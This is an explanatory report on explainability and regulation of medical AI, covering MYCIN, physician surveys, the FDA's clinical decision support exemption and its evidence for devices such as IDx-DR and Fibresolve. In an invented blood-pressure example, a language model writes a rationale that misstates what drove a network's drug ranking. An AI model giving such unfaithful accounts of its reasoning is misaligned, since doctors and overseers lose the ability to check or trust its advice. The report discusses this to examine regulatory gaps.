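Clancey also found that MYCIN could not justify the order of its questions. The order often had no medical basis, because the program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order.

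Swartout saw the same gap in a program for dosing the heart drug digitalis. When medical students and fellows tried it in 1979, one asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program could not explain, so Swartout told them that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. He compared the problem to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

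A faithful explanation can therefore leave a doctor unable to tell whether the advice is medically sound. MYCIN's users could sometimes work out the reasons themselves, since specialists had helped to write the rules in ordinary medical terms. However, Gilbert's review of the field, *Explanation and dialogue* (1989), concluded that such explanations helped people debug the rules but were of limited value to most users.

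### Good advice that never reached the wards

In two early evaluations, specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases of blood infection and approved about 75% of it. This disappointed the builders, who had wanted at least 90% before any clinical use. They also saw signs that the specialists, who knew they were assessing a computer, judged it by different and perhaps stricter criteria than they would a human consultant. *The Problem of Evaluation* quotes one specialist who doubted that the computer had an adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

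In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore hid the source of the advice. They collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases: MYCIN's, those of eight people at Stanford, and the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions judged every prescription without knowing who had written it or that a computer was involved. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

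| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases approved by a majority of the judges, five or more of eight (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford faculty specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
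| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest share of acceptable ratings, but the best faculty member came within two ratings of it, and ten cases are too few to tell which was better. MYCIN's advice on these cases seems to have been about as good as a specialist's. The judges saw only prescriptions, so the study didn't test the value of MYCIN's explanations.

The blinded study showed that the 90% target had been unrealistic. No prescriber, human or machine, won approval from a majority of the judges in more than seven of the ten cases, and any two judges disagreed about a given prescription roughly four times in ten. The builders had held the program to a standard without knowing whether specialists could meet it. This resembles an unintended double standard, and it was discovered only because Yu and colleagues scored people and the program in the same way. The builders' suspicion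 that judges were biased remained unproven. MYCIN's approval rate was no higher in the blinded study, but the cases and the method had also changed.

MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. The team had planned to test it on hospital wards but never did, and stopped developing it in 1978. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives the builders' reasons, most of them practical:

- Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics and felt no need for help.
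- A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the shared computer was busy.
- Doctors had to find a terminal and type their answers, including laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held.
- Two of the project's medical experts were leaving, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the researchers wanted to move on to new designs.

MYCIN's builders came to expect that doctors would reject it despite its accurate advice and its explanations. They never offered it to doctors on the wards, so its history does not show whether explanations would have persuaded any of them. Their next program, ONCOCIN, helped manage chemotherapy and went into limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in 1981. Using it took five to seven minutes and replaced a form that doctors had been filling in by hand.

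### What doctors asked for

Throughout the 1970s, the MYCIN team believed that doctors had rejected earlier statistical programs largely because those programs could not explain their advice. The team admitted it could not prove this without a controlled study in a clinic. It instead ran a survey, which Teach and Shortliffe (1981) describe in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*.

Of the 146 doctors who replied, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford and answered before it began. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors from a random sample of 149. The doctors rated 15 statements about what a computer system for advising doctors should be able to do, on a scale from −2 to +2. A positive score meant that they considered the ability important.

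| Rank | The system should… | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to doctors | 1.42 |
| 2 | be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| 3 | display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| 4 | improve the cost efficiency of tests and treatments | 0.85 |
| 13 | never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| 14 | never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
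| 15 | become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Explanation ranked first among the 15 statements, and the two about freedom from error ranked 13th and 14th. Doctors agreed less about error than about explanation. The standard deviation (the spread of the answers) was about 1.3 for each error statement and 0.80 for explanation, so some doctors evidently did want a system that never failed.

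The survey did not test whether doctors cared more about explanations than about accuracy. None of its statements covered whether the system should be as accurate as a specialist. A doctor could reject "never make an incorrect diagnosis" as impossible and still insist on an error rate of 1%. The survey also did not measure what doctors expected of human consultants, so it cannot show a double standard, unlike the later Copenhagen poll, which covered error rates for both. Teach and Shortliffe went beyond their data when they advised designers that doctors would accept a system that performed as well as a human expert, provided it could explain itself, and would reject one that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was.

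The survey has one piece of evidence against the idea that intolerance of error drives the demand for explanations. Teach and Shortliffe used factor analysis, a method that groups statements that people tend to answer alike. The two error statements formed one group, and explanation fell into another with abilities such as common sense. The correlation between the two groups was at most 0.19, so doctors who insisted on an infallible system were hardly more likely than others to want explanations. This evidence is weak because the error statements measured only a demand for perfection, but we would expect a higher correlation if the idea were true.

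The sample was also narrow. Nearly all the doctors had ties to Stanford or another academic centre, and more than half had signed up for a course on the subject. The demands of those who had signed up did not differ from those of the other doctors, which is some reassurance. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledged that they could not generalise with certainty to doctors across the country. They also believed in the value of explanations before they ran the survey.

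The survey is good evidence that, before opaque models became common in medicine, some doctors already wanted explanations and developers saw them as a way to win acceptance. It recorded doctors' wishes, and no authority required MYCIN to explain anything, so it is not evidence about regulation. The builders also had a reason for explanations that does not depend on distrust of machines. Doctors are legally and morally responsible for the drugs they prescribe, so they need to understand why a recommendation suits the patient, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

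Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", but they did not add that the justification should match the program's reasoning. That requirement was hardly necessary for MYCIN, because a doctor persuaded by a trace of its rules had at least seen the rules behind the advice. A heat map can be understandable and persuasive even if it shows incorrectly what the model relied on.

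## The US exemption for software whose basis a doctor can review

MYCIN's builders added explanations to win doctors over. In the United States, an explanation can now help a program avoid regulation as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016, removed several kinds of medical software from the legal definition of a device. One is clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It is exempt if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

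The maker of an exempt program needs no 510(k) clearance or other authorisation, so the FDA does not check the program's accuracy before doctors use it. Exempt programs are missing from Lee and Youn's count of 1,430 authorised AI devices.

*The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), a law article, says Congress was trying to end confusion about which software the FDA could regulate. Congress kept some safeguards. Software that meets the legal test for the highest-risk class of device still counts as a device. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring a program back under regulation if they find it reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

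### The four criteria

The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's reading of the law. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may satisfy the law in some other way, but a program has to meet all four criteria to be exempt.

1. **No images or signals.** The program must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. This rules out every program that reads chest X-rays, however well it explains itself. A program may still use the radiologist's written report on the X-ray. Similarly, it may use one blood glucose result from a laboratory, but not the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor.
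2. **Medical information.** The program must work with information such as symptoms, test results, clinical guidelines or published studies. The relevance of patient information to care needs support from "well-understood and accepted sources". A heart-risk score that uses genetic variants with no established relevance would fail.
3. **Recommendations to a professional.** Software that advises patients or their carers remains a device. The FDA also takes "recommendations" to mean options, such as a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat. In its view, software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment does not meet this criterion.
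4. **Independent review.** The maker must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and not to rely primarily on them.

The independent-review criterion depends on what the maker intends. The law does not require evidence that doctors who use the program actually review anything.

### What a developer has to show

To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that the developer provide four kinds of information, either in the software or in its labelling:

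- the intended use, including which professionals and which patients the program is for;
- the inputs, with instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality of data the program needs;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything unknown, such as a missing test result.

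One example in the guidance is a program that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It qualifies if the doctor receives the full study reports, a summary of how strong each study is, the basis for the ranking, and a note of which studies best match the patient. Another example is a program that suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease, based on their age and how far they walk each day. It compares the patient's step count with those of similar patients and warns the doctor if any days are missing from the count.

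Two of the examples fail, and both appear in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the same document. A program that ranks depression treatments fails because it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, fails because doctors cannot tell which facts it took from the patient's record, or whether its validation data were independent of its development data. They also cannot understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

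The mammogram program does not qualify for the exemption, even though its maker supplies a summary of its performance. Good performance alone is therefore not enough. A program with no explanation can still be marketed, but only as a regulated device.

### The 2022 and 2026 versions

The FDA published drafts of the guidance in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. DLA Piper's *Your clinical decision support software may now be regulated by FDA* (2022) notes that the final version replaced the draft's risk levels with new concepts such as automation bias. This made the exemption much narrower. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, one of whom now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the law.

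The FDA replaced that version on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They add that the agency did not seek public comment first, which was unusual for changes of this size. The 2022 wording is available in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*.

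| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single specific recommendation | Fails the recommendation criterion, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk scores | Count as a specific output, so the software is a device | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for some, such as a score for future heart disease |
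| Time-critical decisions | Fail both the recommendation and independent-review criteria | Discussed mainly under independent review, which they fail |
| Causes of automation bias | A single output, or too little time | Too little time |
| Account of the method | A summary of "the logic or methods relied upon" | A summary of "the general approach relied upon", which could include the logic or methods |

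Under the new policy on single recommendations, called enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device, but the FDA chooses not to apply the rules and can change its mind. The policy answers a reasonable complaint in Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022), which pointed out that when one diagnosis is by far the most probable, adding unlikely ones to make a list could do more harm than good.

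The change on time-critical decisions has a limited effect, because software for such decisions already failed the independent-review criterion in 2022. Gonzalez and Newberger conclude that it makes no practical difference to software that was already regulated on those grounds. The change does keep software for urgent decisions outside the new enforcement discretion, which covers only programs that meet every other criterion. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can benefit from the discretion, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA has not specified a cutoff between these time frames. MYCIN would probably still be a device, despite its faithful explanations, because meningitis needs urgent treatment.

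The FDA also removed its earlier warning that doctors are more likely to accept an answer uncritically when the software offers only one. The guidance gives no evidence that this risk has fallen, and the only research it cites on automation bias is a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decisions.

The guidance has not changed substantially since. The FDA reissued it on 29 January to remove leftover references to time-critical decisions from its discussion of the recommendation criterion. Faruq and Deoras (2026) gave the same interpretation in a March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, and the FDA still lists the January version as final.

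In August the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive notes that the paper is not new policy. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* describes the proposed "competency assessment", which is loosely modelled on how doctors train and consists of benchmark tests followed by confirmation in the clinic. This approach would emphasise measured performance, but only for software that counts as a device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked the agency not to apply the term "device" to software outside the legal definition.

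### Whether the stated basis must be the real one

The "basis" for a recommendation can mean either the evidence that supports the advice, such as a guideline or a clinical trial, or whatever caused the program to give that advice. The two are the same in a program that simply applies a guideline, but they can differ in an opaque model. An explanation of the model's advice may then give good medical evidence that was not what caused the advice.

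Parts of the guidance suggest that the basis for a recommendation is what actually caused it. The mammogram program does not qualify partly because doctors cannot see which variables "influenced" its recommendations, and a list of variables that had no influence would not show them. The FDA also thinks it helps doctors to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient". On a strict reading, if a program's explanation misstates its logic, nobody can use it to review the basis for the program's advice.

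However, the FDA does not ask developers in its guidance to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. It says they may need usability testing "in some cases", but that would show only whether doctors can understand and use the information. The FDA does not routinely check faithfulness itself, because makers of exempt programs do not have to submit anything. The 2026 wording also allows developers to describe the method in more general terms. Gonzalez and Newberger, who thought the 2022 requirements were almost impossible to meet, welcome this change for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms.

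This supports one part of the hypothesis about regulators. A developer can follow the FDA's recommendations by giving an explanation that doctors find sensible, even if nobody has compared it with the model's behaviour.

The rule fits the rest of the hypothesis poorly. The FDA explains its reading of the independent-review criterion by citing automation bias, so its stated worry is that doctors will trust software too much, not too little. The exemption also sets no maximum error rate, and an explanation exempts a program from FDA review instead of adding to the FDA's requirements. The rule Congress passed made such software easier to sell, though none of this shows its members' private motives.

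### Two invented products

Suppose two companies sell software to help family doctors choose a drug for high blood pressure. One patient is a 62-year-old woman with diabetes and protein in her urine, a sign of kidney damage. The guideline's first choice for patients like her is an ACE inhibitor, because this type of drug also protects the kidneys.

The first product compares the patient's record with the guideline, rule by rule. It lists an ACE inhibitor at the top, quotes the rule, shows the three facts that matched it, and warns that her record has no recent potassium result. The doctor finds an old letter, which the software had not read, saying that the patient's tongue swelled when she took an ACE inhibitor years ago, and chooses another treatment. This product should qualify for the exemption because the basis it shows is the logic it actually used, as with MYCIN, and the doctor can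 see what it left out.

The second product is a neural network trained on 400,000 patient records to predict which drug doctors prescribed. In those clinics, doctors usually gave patients over 60 a different drug, amlodipine, whatever their urine tests showed. The network learned to go by age. It puts amlodipine first for this patient, and a separate language model then writes a rationale:

> Guidelines include amlodipine among the first choices for high blood pressure. This ranking takes account of the patient's diabetes and kidney results.

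The first sentence is true, but the network never consulted a guideline. The second sentence is false.

This product could still appear to qualify for the exemption. It uses ordinary medical information, offers a doctor a list of options and is not for emergencies. The company also names the inputs, describes the method as machine learning, and reports that the network's first choice matched the doctor's prescription in 85% of test cases. That figure is not reliable evidence of quality, because it partly measures how well the network copied a bad prescribing habit.

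On the strict reading, the product fails, because its rationale misstates what influenced the ranking. The company could discover this by rerunning the network, first with a different urine result and then with the patient's age changed from 62 to 52. If only the change in age altered the ranking, the rationale would be wrong. But the FDA does not recommend this test, and a doctor reading the rationale would have no reason to suspect a problem. Studies of language models that explain their own medical answers have examined how often the explanations misstate what influenced the answers.

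### Checking the advice instead of the software

The best defence of the rule is that the doctor may not need to know how the software reached its answer. A doctor who checks this patient's record and the guideline will find that she has protein in her urine and that the recommended first treatment is an ACE inhibitor. The mistake is then obvious, even though the network is opaque and its rationale is false.

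Doctors treat advice from people in much the same way. They cannot inspect a colleague's brain, but they can check the colleague's suggestion against the patient's record and the published evidence. On this view, the exemption holds software to the same standard as a colleague or a textbook. Doctors would still need to make this check even if the software explained its reasoning faithfully, as MYCIN did.

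This defence works well for a choice between treatments covered by a guideline, but it is much weaker for risk scores. One program that the FDA would now leave alone estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days of a lung transplant. If it gives a risk of 18%, the doctor can check that the patient's details are correct and read the studies behind the estimate, but cannot tell from one patient whether 18% is right, since the patient will either live or die. Testing the estimate would take many patients. If it is accurate, about 18 of every 100 patients given a risk of 18% should die within 90 days. Gonzalez and Newberger worry that this kind of software will reach doctors without proper validation. The FDA asks developers to describe their validation studies, but it does not review those studies before sale if the software is exempt or covered by enforcement discretion.

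The other weakness is that doctors may not have time to review the advice. The FDA accepts that they cannot do so properly in an emergency, but in its examples from other settings it assumes the doctor has "sufficient time and training". Many ordinary clinics are also rushed. If a doctor sees 25 patients a day and spends three minutes checking one recommendation for each, the checks take 75 minutes. Reading the full study reports behind a ranking of chemotherapy drugs would take far longer. DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a blog post on the new guidance, calls the principle sound but warns that the quality of explanations will vary and that "automation bias is real".

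The time problem is worst for the second blood-pressure product. A doctor who checks every recommendation from scratch saves little time by using it, but reading only the rationale means relying on the one part of the product that hides the error. The guidance cites no experiments that tested whether explanations help doctors catch wrong advice in practice.

Some health care providers do not want the job of judging the software. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups urged the FDA in October 2026 to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. Their request concerned regulated devices, but the argument is stronger for exempt software, because the FDA does not review it before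 sale and the doctor may be the only outside check.

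## What the FDA has accepted as evidence for AI devices

Makers of programs that read X-rays or other scans need the FDA's authorisation, because these programs do not qualify for the exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA's decisions on these programs are a good test of whether distrust of machines led the agency to demand explanations. If it had, makers would have had to supply explanations to reach the market, but most reached it without doing so.

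The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* notes that none of them uses generative AI. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete, because the agency finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

### How many devices explain themselves

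The most useful count of what these devices show doctors is limited to software that helps interpret medical images, and covers January 2016 to October 2023. The researchers identified ten FDA product codes for such software, read each product's public summary, and recorded the product's intended use, inputs and outputs. They excluded older programs that did not use deep learning. Two people reviewed every entry. They found 140 clearances for 104 products, because the FDA had cleared some products more than once.

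Triage programs, which flag suspicious scans so that a radiologist reads them sooner, made up 59% of the products. Another 19% were detection programs, which mark suspicious spots on the image. The rest gave a diagnostic score or category, combined detection with diagnosis, or made a diagnosis without a doctor.

Most products gave only a yes-or-no output. Among those that graded the level of suspicion, numerical scores were three times as common as categories such as "low" and "high".

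Under the study's generous definition, even a simple box around a suspicious area counted as an explanation. Triage programs still offered none, so at least 59% of the products gave the doctor an answer with nothing to support it. Products that did offer an explanation usually marked a location with a box or a heat map. Five described the finding in words, such as "round", five gave a measurement, such as the size of a lesion, and one displayed similar images from its training data.

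None of the 104 products had a counterfactual explanation, which would reveal more than a location because it shows the smallest change to the image that would reverse the product's answer.

Location marks are the kind of explanation that doctors see most often elsewhere, but the FDA category for triage programs, the most common type of product, does not allow them. Triage programs change the order in which radiologists read scans, and radiologists must still read each one in full.

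These figures are three years old, and *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) does not update them because it does not count explanations. It classifies 1,016 authorisations by what the AI does, and the most common use is still measuring features of images. Explanations are also scarce in research on portable scanners and similar equipment. Of the 20 studies covered by *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review, 15 did not mention explainability and only two showed explanations to users.

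### IDx-DR: a diagnosis without a doctor

Two De Novo decisions show in more detail what the FDA asks for. In a De Novo decision, the FDA creates a new category of device and sets "special controls", conditions that later devices in the category must also meet.

IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness if not treated in time. Staff at a family doctor's clinic take two photographs of each eye. The software then reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy, or that the photographs are too poor to judge. No doctor reads the images first. The FDA granted the request for IDx-DR on 11 April 2018, three months after receiving it, and its summary of the decision is available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*.

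At ten primary care sites, the maker enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never done eye imaging and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then took more detailed images with a different camera, and three expert readers at a specialist centre graded these without seeing the software's result. Their majority verdict was the standard for judging the software.

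Both sets of results were usable for 819 people.

| | Threshold set in advance | Result | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 81.9% to 92.9% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 89.5% (556 of 621) | 86.9% to 93.1% |

The software passed the specificity threshold comfortably but the sensitivity threshold by a smaller margin. If it had missed five more people with the disease, sensitivity would have fallen below the threshold, and the confidence interval for sensitivity includes values below it. The specialist centre had no completed grading for 35 participants. In the worst case, where all 35 had the disease, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

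The software caught everyone with retinopathy above a certain grade of severity, so the 25 people it missed had milder damage. But it missed 3 of the 19 people whose detailed scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. The FDA judged the risk from missed cases acceptable because the disease progresses slowly and patients would be screened again.

The special controls require makers to test accuracy under realistic conditions, measure how much results vary between users and cameras, train the operators, and test whether the training works. Makers also need a protocol for deciding when a software change is large enough to affect safety. The label must report the accuracy results and warn users that the device screens for only one disease.

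None of these controls requires the software to explain a result to the doctor or the patient. The maker had to describe its algorithms to the FDA, which noted that the design could analyse the disease features that matter to a retina specialist. The FDA therefore took some interest in how the software works, but it based its finding of safety and effectiveness on the trial.

According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared a 2022 version of the software after the maker ran it on data from the same trial and it scored almost the same as the original. Reusing the data is a reasonable way to check that an update has not made the software worse, but it cannot show how the software performs on newer patients.

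### Fibresolve: a yes-or-no answer for specialists

Fibresolve is a harder case because the FDA authorised it on weaker evidence. The software analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors can easily confuse the disease with other lung diseases that need different treatment. RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN220040* dates the decision to 12 January 2024.

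Fibresolve gives one of two answers, "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* states that the software "does not provide any visual aid to the clinician". It does not look for the signs that radiologists use, so a doctor cannot infer from a positive answer that any particular sign is present.

The maker tested Fibresolve on 300 past cases and compared it with five specialists who saw the scans and the patients' records but no results from invasive tests. The maker's targets were a specificity above 80% and a sensitivity no worse than the specialists'. Fibresolve met both, with a specificity of 87% and a sensitivity of 41%, compared with 96% and 13% for the specialists.

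The FDA objected to these targets because each used a different comparison, and both favoured the software. The specialists had followed strict instructions to call a case positive only if the scan showed a definite pattern. They therefore raised few false alarms but missed most cases, so their sensitivity was easy to match. The software's specificity had to beat only a fixed 80%, although the specialists' was 96%.

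A program that ignored the scans and flagged 19% of patients at random would have a sensitivity of about 19% and a specificity of about 81%. Both figures would exceed the targets, even though the program would be useless. Fibresolve did much better than that, but meeting the two targets was not enough to show it.

The FDA gave more weight to the 137 cases with scans of the type that the label allows. According to counts calculated from the published percentages, Fibresolve flagged 22 of the 40 patients with the disease and 17 of the 97 without it. The specialists identified 8 of the 40 and raised 5 false alarms. The software found many more patients but raised over three times as many false alarms, which could lead patients to miss a treatment that would cure their actual disease.

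The test cases also dated from 2005 to 2018, and scanners and diagnostic guidelines had changed since. The FDA described the comparison as "substandard" and the statistical methods as "inappropriate", and concluded that the device offered only a "small probable benefit".

The FDA dealt with these doubts through human review and monitoring. The label says Fibresolve is to be used during, or in the lead-up to, a multidisciplinary discussion, where specialists weigh the scan alongside the patient's history and other tests. It also warns that the software cannot rule out the disease. The FDA also required the maker to run a study on modern scans after the product went on sale and to update the label with the results.

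| Control | IDx-DR | Fibresolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy testing before sale | Required | Required |
| Comparison with clinicians or another suitable control | Not required | Required |
| Study after sale | Not required | Required |
| Training programme for users | Required | Not required |
| Accuracy results and warnings on the label | Required | Required |
| Use alongside other clinical findings | Not required to obtain a result | Required by the label |
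| Explanation of each result | Not required | Not required |

Specialists can use an unexplained answer as they would a laboratory result, if they know how often it is wrong. With a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 82%, a positive answer multiplies the odds of disease by 0.55 / 0.18, or about 3. A group that put the probability of disease at 30% before seeing the answer should raise it to about 57%. That calculation needs accurate figures for current patients and scanners, which the post-sale study was meant to provide and an explanation of the answer would not have supplied.

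An explanation could still have helped the specialists spot a false alarm, for instance by showing that the software had responded to something outside the lungs. Without one, they have to rely on their own reading of the scan and the other tests. The FDA cleared a later version on 7 November 2025, which, according to Innolitics, still has no image viewer or visual output.

### Accuracy without doctors or patient outcomes

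IDx-DR's trial enrolled patients in the clinics where the software would be used, which is unusual. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviewed the public documents for 717 radiology devices authorised up to June 2024. They reported clinical testing for 208 devices (29%), prospective testing for 33 (5%), and testing with a person using the device for 56 (8%). Only six devices had all three. The true numbers may be higher, since the documents often leave out details.

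The share also depends on what counts as a clinical study. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that researchers found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 AI devices (56%) at the time of clearance. They covered every specialty and probably counted more kinds of study as clinical.

The 8% figure matters most for human review. Most of these devices are meant to be used by a doctor, but a test of the program alone cannot show how often the doctor will reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

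Tests of whether a device improves patients' health are rarer still. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for such tests among all AI devices authorised up to 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device and company names together with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also took trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries and looked for publications from those trials.

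They counted a trial as an outcome test only if its main measure was a direct benefit or harm to patients. Deaths, strokes, heart attacks and readmissions qualified, as did quality of life, symptoms and the ability to carry out daily activities. Diagnostic accuracy did not qualify, and neither did faster work or a shorter hospital stay on its own.

| Evidence found | Devices (of 1,357) |
| --- | --- |
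| A registered trial | 34 (2.5%) |
| Results posted on the trial register | 12 (0.9%) |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 (0.9%) |
| A trial mainly measuring patient outcomes | 3 (0.2%) |

The count of three devices is probably too low. The search could miss unregistered trials, companies' unpublished studies, and trials that began after clearance and so do not appear in the 510(k) summary. It also excluded any trial that recorded deaths or strokes only as a secondary measure. But even if the search found only one outcome trial in ten, the true figure would be about 30 devices, or 2%. Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of devices without AI, so they cannot tell whether AI devices are tested less well than other devices.

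Some devices don't need an outcome trial. If doctors already know that treating retinopathy early saves sight, an accurate test for it should help patients, provided they attend follow-up appointments. That inference is weaker for Fibresolve, because an extra diagnosis may be wrong and lead to the wrong treatment. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a co-author of the study advises buyers to ask for the trial's registration number and main measure, whether its patients resemble their own, and who was excluded.

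Recalls give a rough idea of what testing before sale misses. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall does not mean that a patient was harmed, and the recall rate is hard to judge without the rate for similar devices that do not use AI. Still, better accuracy testing might have caught measurement errors.

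Abulibdeh and colleagues want much stricter rules. They call for tests on diverse patient data before clearance, prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients afterwards. Their proposals do not include explanations for individual results.

### What the FDA says about explanations

The FDA encourages makers to explain their devices. In 2024 it published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* with the Canadian and British regulators. The document defines transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. Logic is how the device reached a result, or the basis for that result. Explainability is the degree to which the logic can be explained in a way that a person can understand.

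Under this definition, a device can be fairly transparent without explaining any of its answers. The regulators say that providing a device's logic is valuable "when this information is available and easily understood", and they offer the principles as considerations, not requirements. An opaque model would satisfy much of what they recommend if its accuracy and limitations were clearly described.

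The principles offer some support for the hypothesis. One reason they give for transparency is that it can foster trust in the technology and encourage its adoption. Another is that it helps users assess a device critically and detect errors, which requires accurate information about the device. However, the principles do not include a test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

A second document, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is draft guidance on managing AI devices from design to everyday use. It recommends what makers should submit to the FDA and how they should address transparency and bias. The FDA said on publication that the draft was "not final" and not "for implementation at this time", so it cannot oblige a maker to explain anything. Even final guidance would not be legally binding. In April 2026 the head of the FDA's device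 centre said that a final version was planned, according to MedTech Dive. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

MedTech Intelligence's *If Your AI Can't Explain Itself, Can FDA Authorize It?* reads the FDA's documents more strictly. It argues that together they make transparency compulsory, starting with a 2021 set of principles on good machine learning practice. But a good label can meet the duty it takes from those principles, which is to communicate a system's purpose, assumptions and limitations. The FDA had also already authorised Fibresolve, an AI system that cannot explain itself.

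### What the record favours

The FDA has mainly relied on accuracy studies, and on human review where those studies left serious doubts. It has treated explanation as optional for devices, although it exempts other software from device regulation only if users can review the basis for its output. This is strong evidence against the idea that intolerance of machine error has led the FDA to require explanations from the devices it authorises. Individual FDA reviewers may still have asked for explanations in private, and makers may add heat maps because hospitals like them.

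Less evidence exists on whether the FDA itself holds machines to a stricter standard than doctors. With Fibresolve, the FDA accepted more false alarms than specialists had raised in exchange for finding more patients, which is hard to reconcile with a stricter limit for machines. The IDx-DR decision cannot settle the question because the trial did not measure how well doctors would have done with the same patients.

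## Breast screening: from computer marks to a randomised trial

Few AI devices have been tested in a trial that followed patients afterwards, but breast screening is an exception. American radiologists began using computer programs to help them read mammograms (breast X-rays) in 1998. Insurers paid for these early programs for years before large studies found no gain in accuracy. A newer AI program did better in a Swedish randomised trial, although it gave radiologists hardly more explanation than the old ones had.

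### Marks on suspicious areas

The FDA approved the M1000 ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection system, on 26 June 1998, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. The radiologist read the mammogram as usual and then switched on the system, which marked suspicious areas. The radiologist looked at those areas again and decided whether any needed follow-up. The marks showed where to look without giving a reason. That could be enough for a system meant to catch oversights, because a radiologist who has overlooked a spot can often judge it on a second look.

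An FDA staff briefing (1998), drawing on the manufacturer's own studies, reported that radiologists found about 80 of every 100 cancers without the device and almost 88 with it. The FDA estimated that radiologists had simply overlooked about half of the 20 they missed, so the device would have caught most of the cancers it could reasonably be expected to catch.

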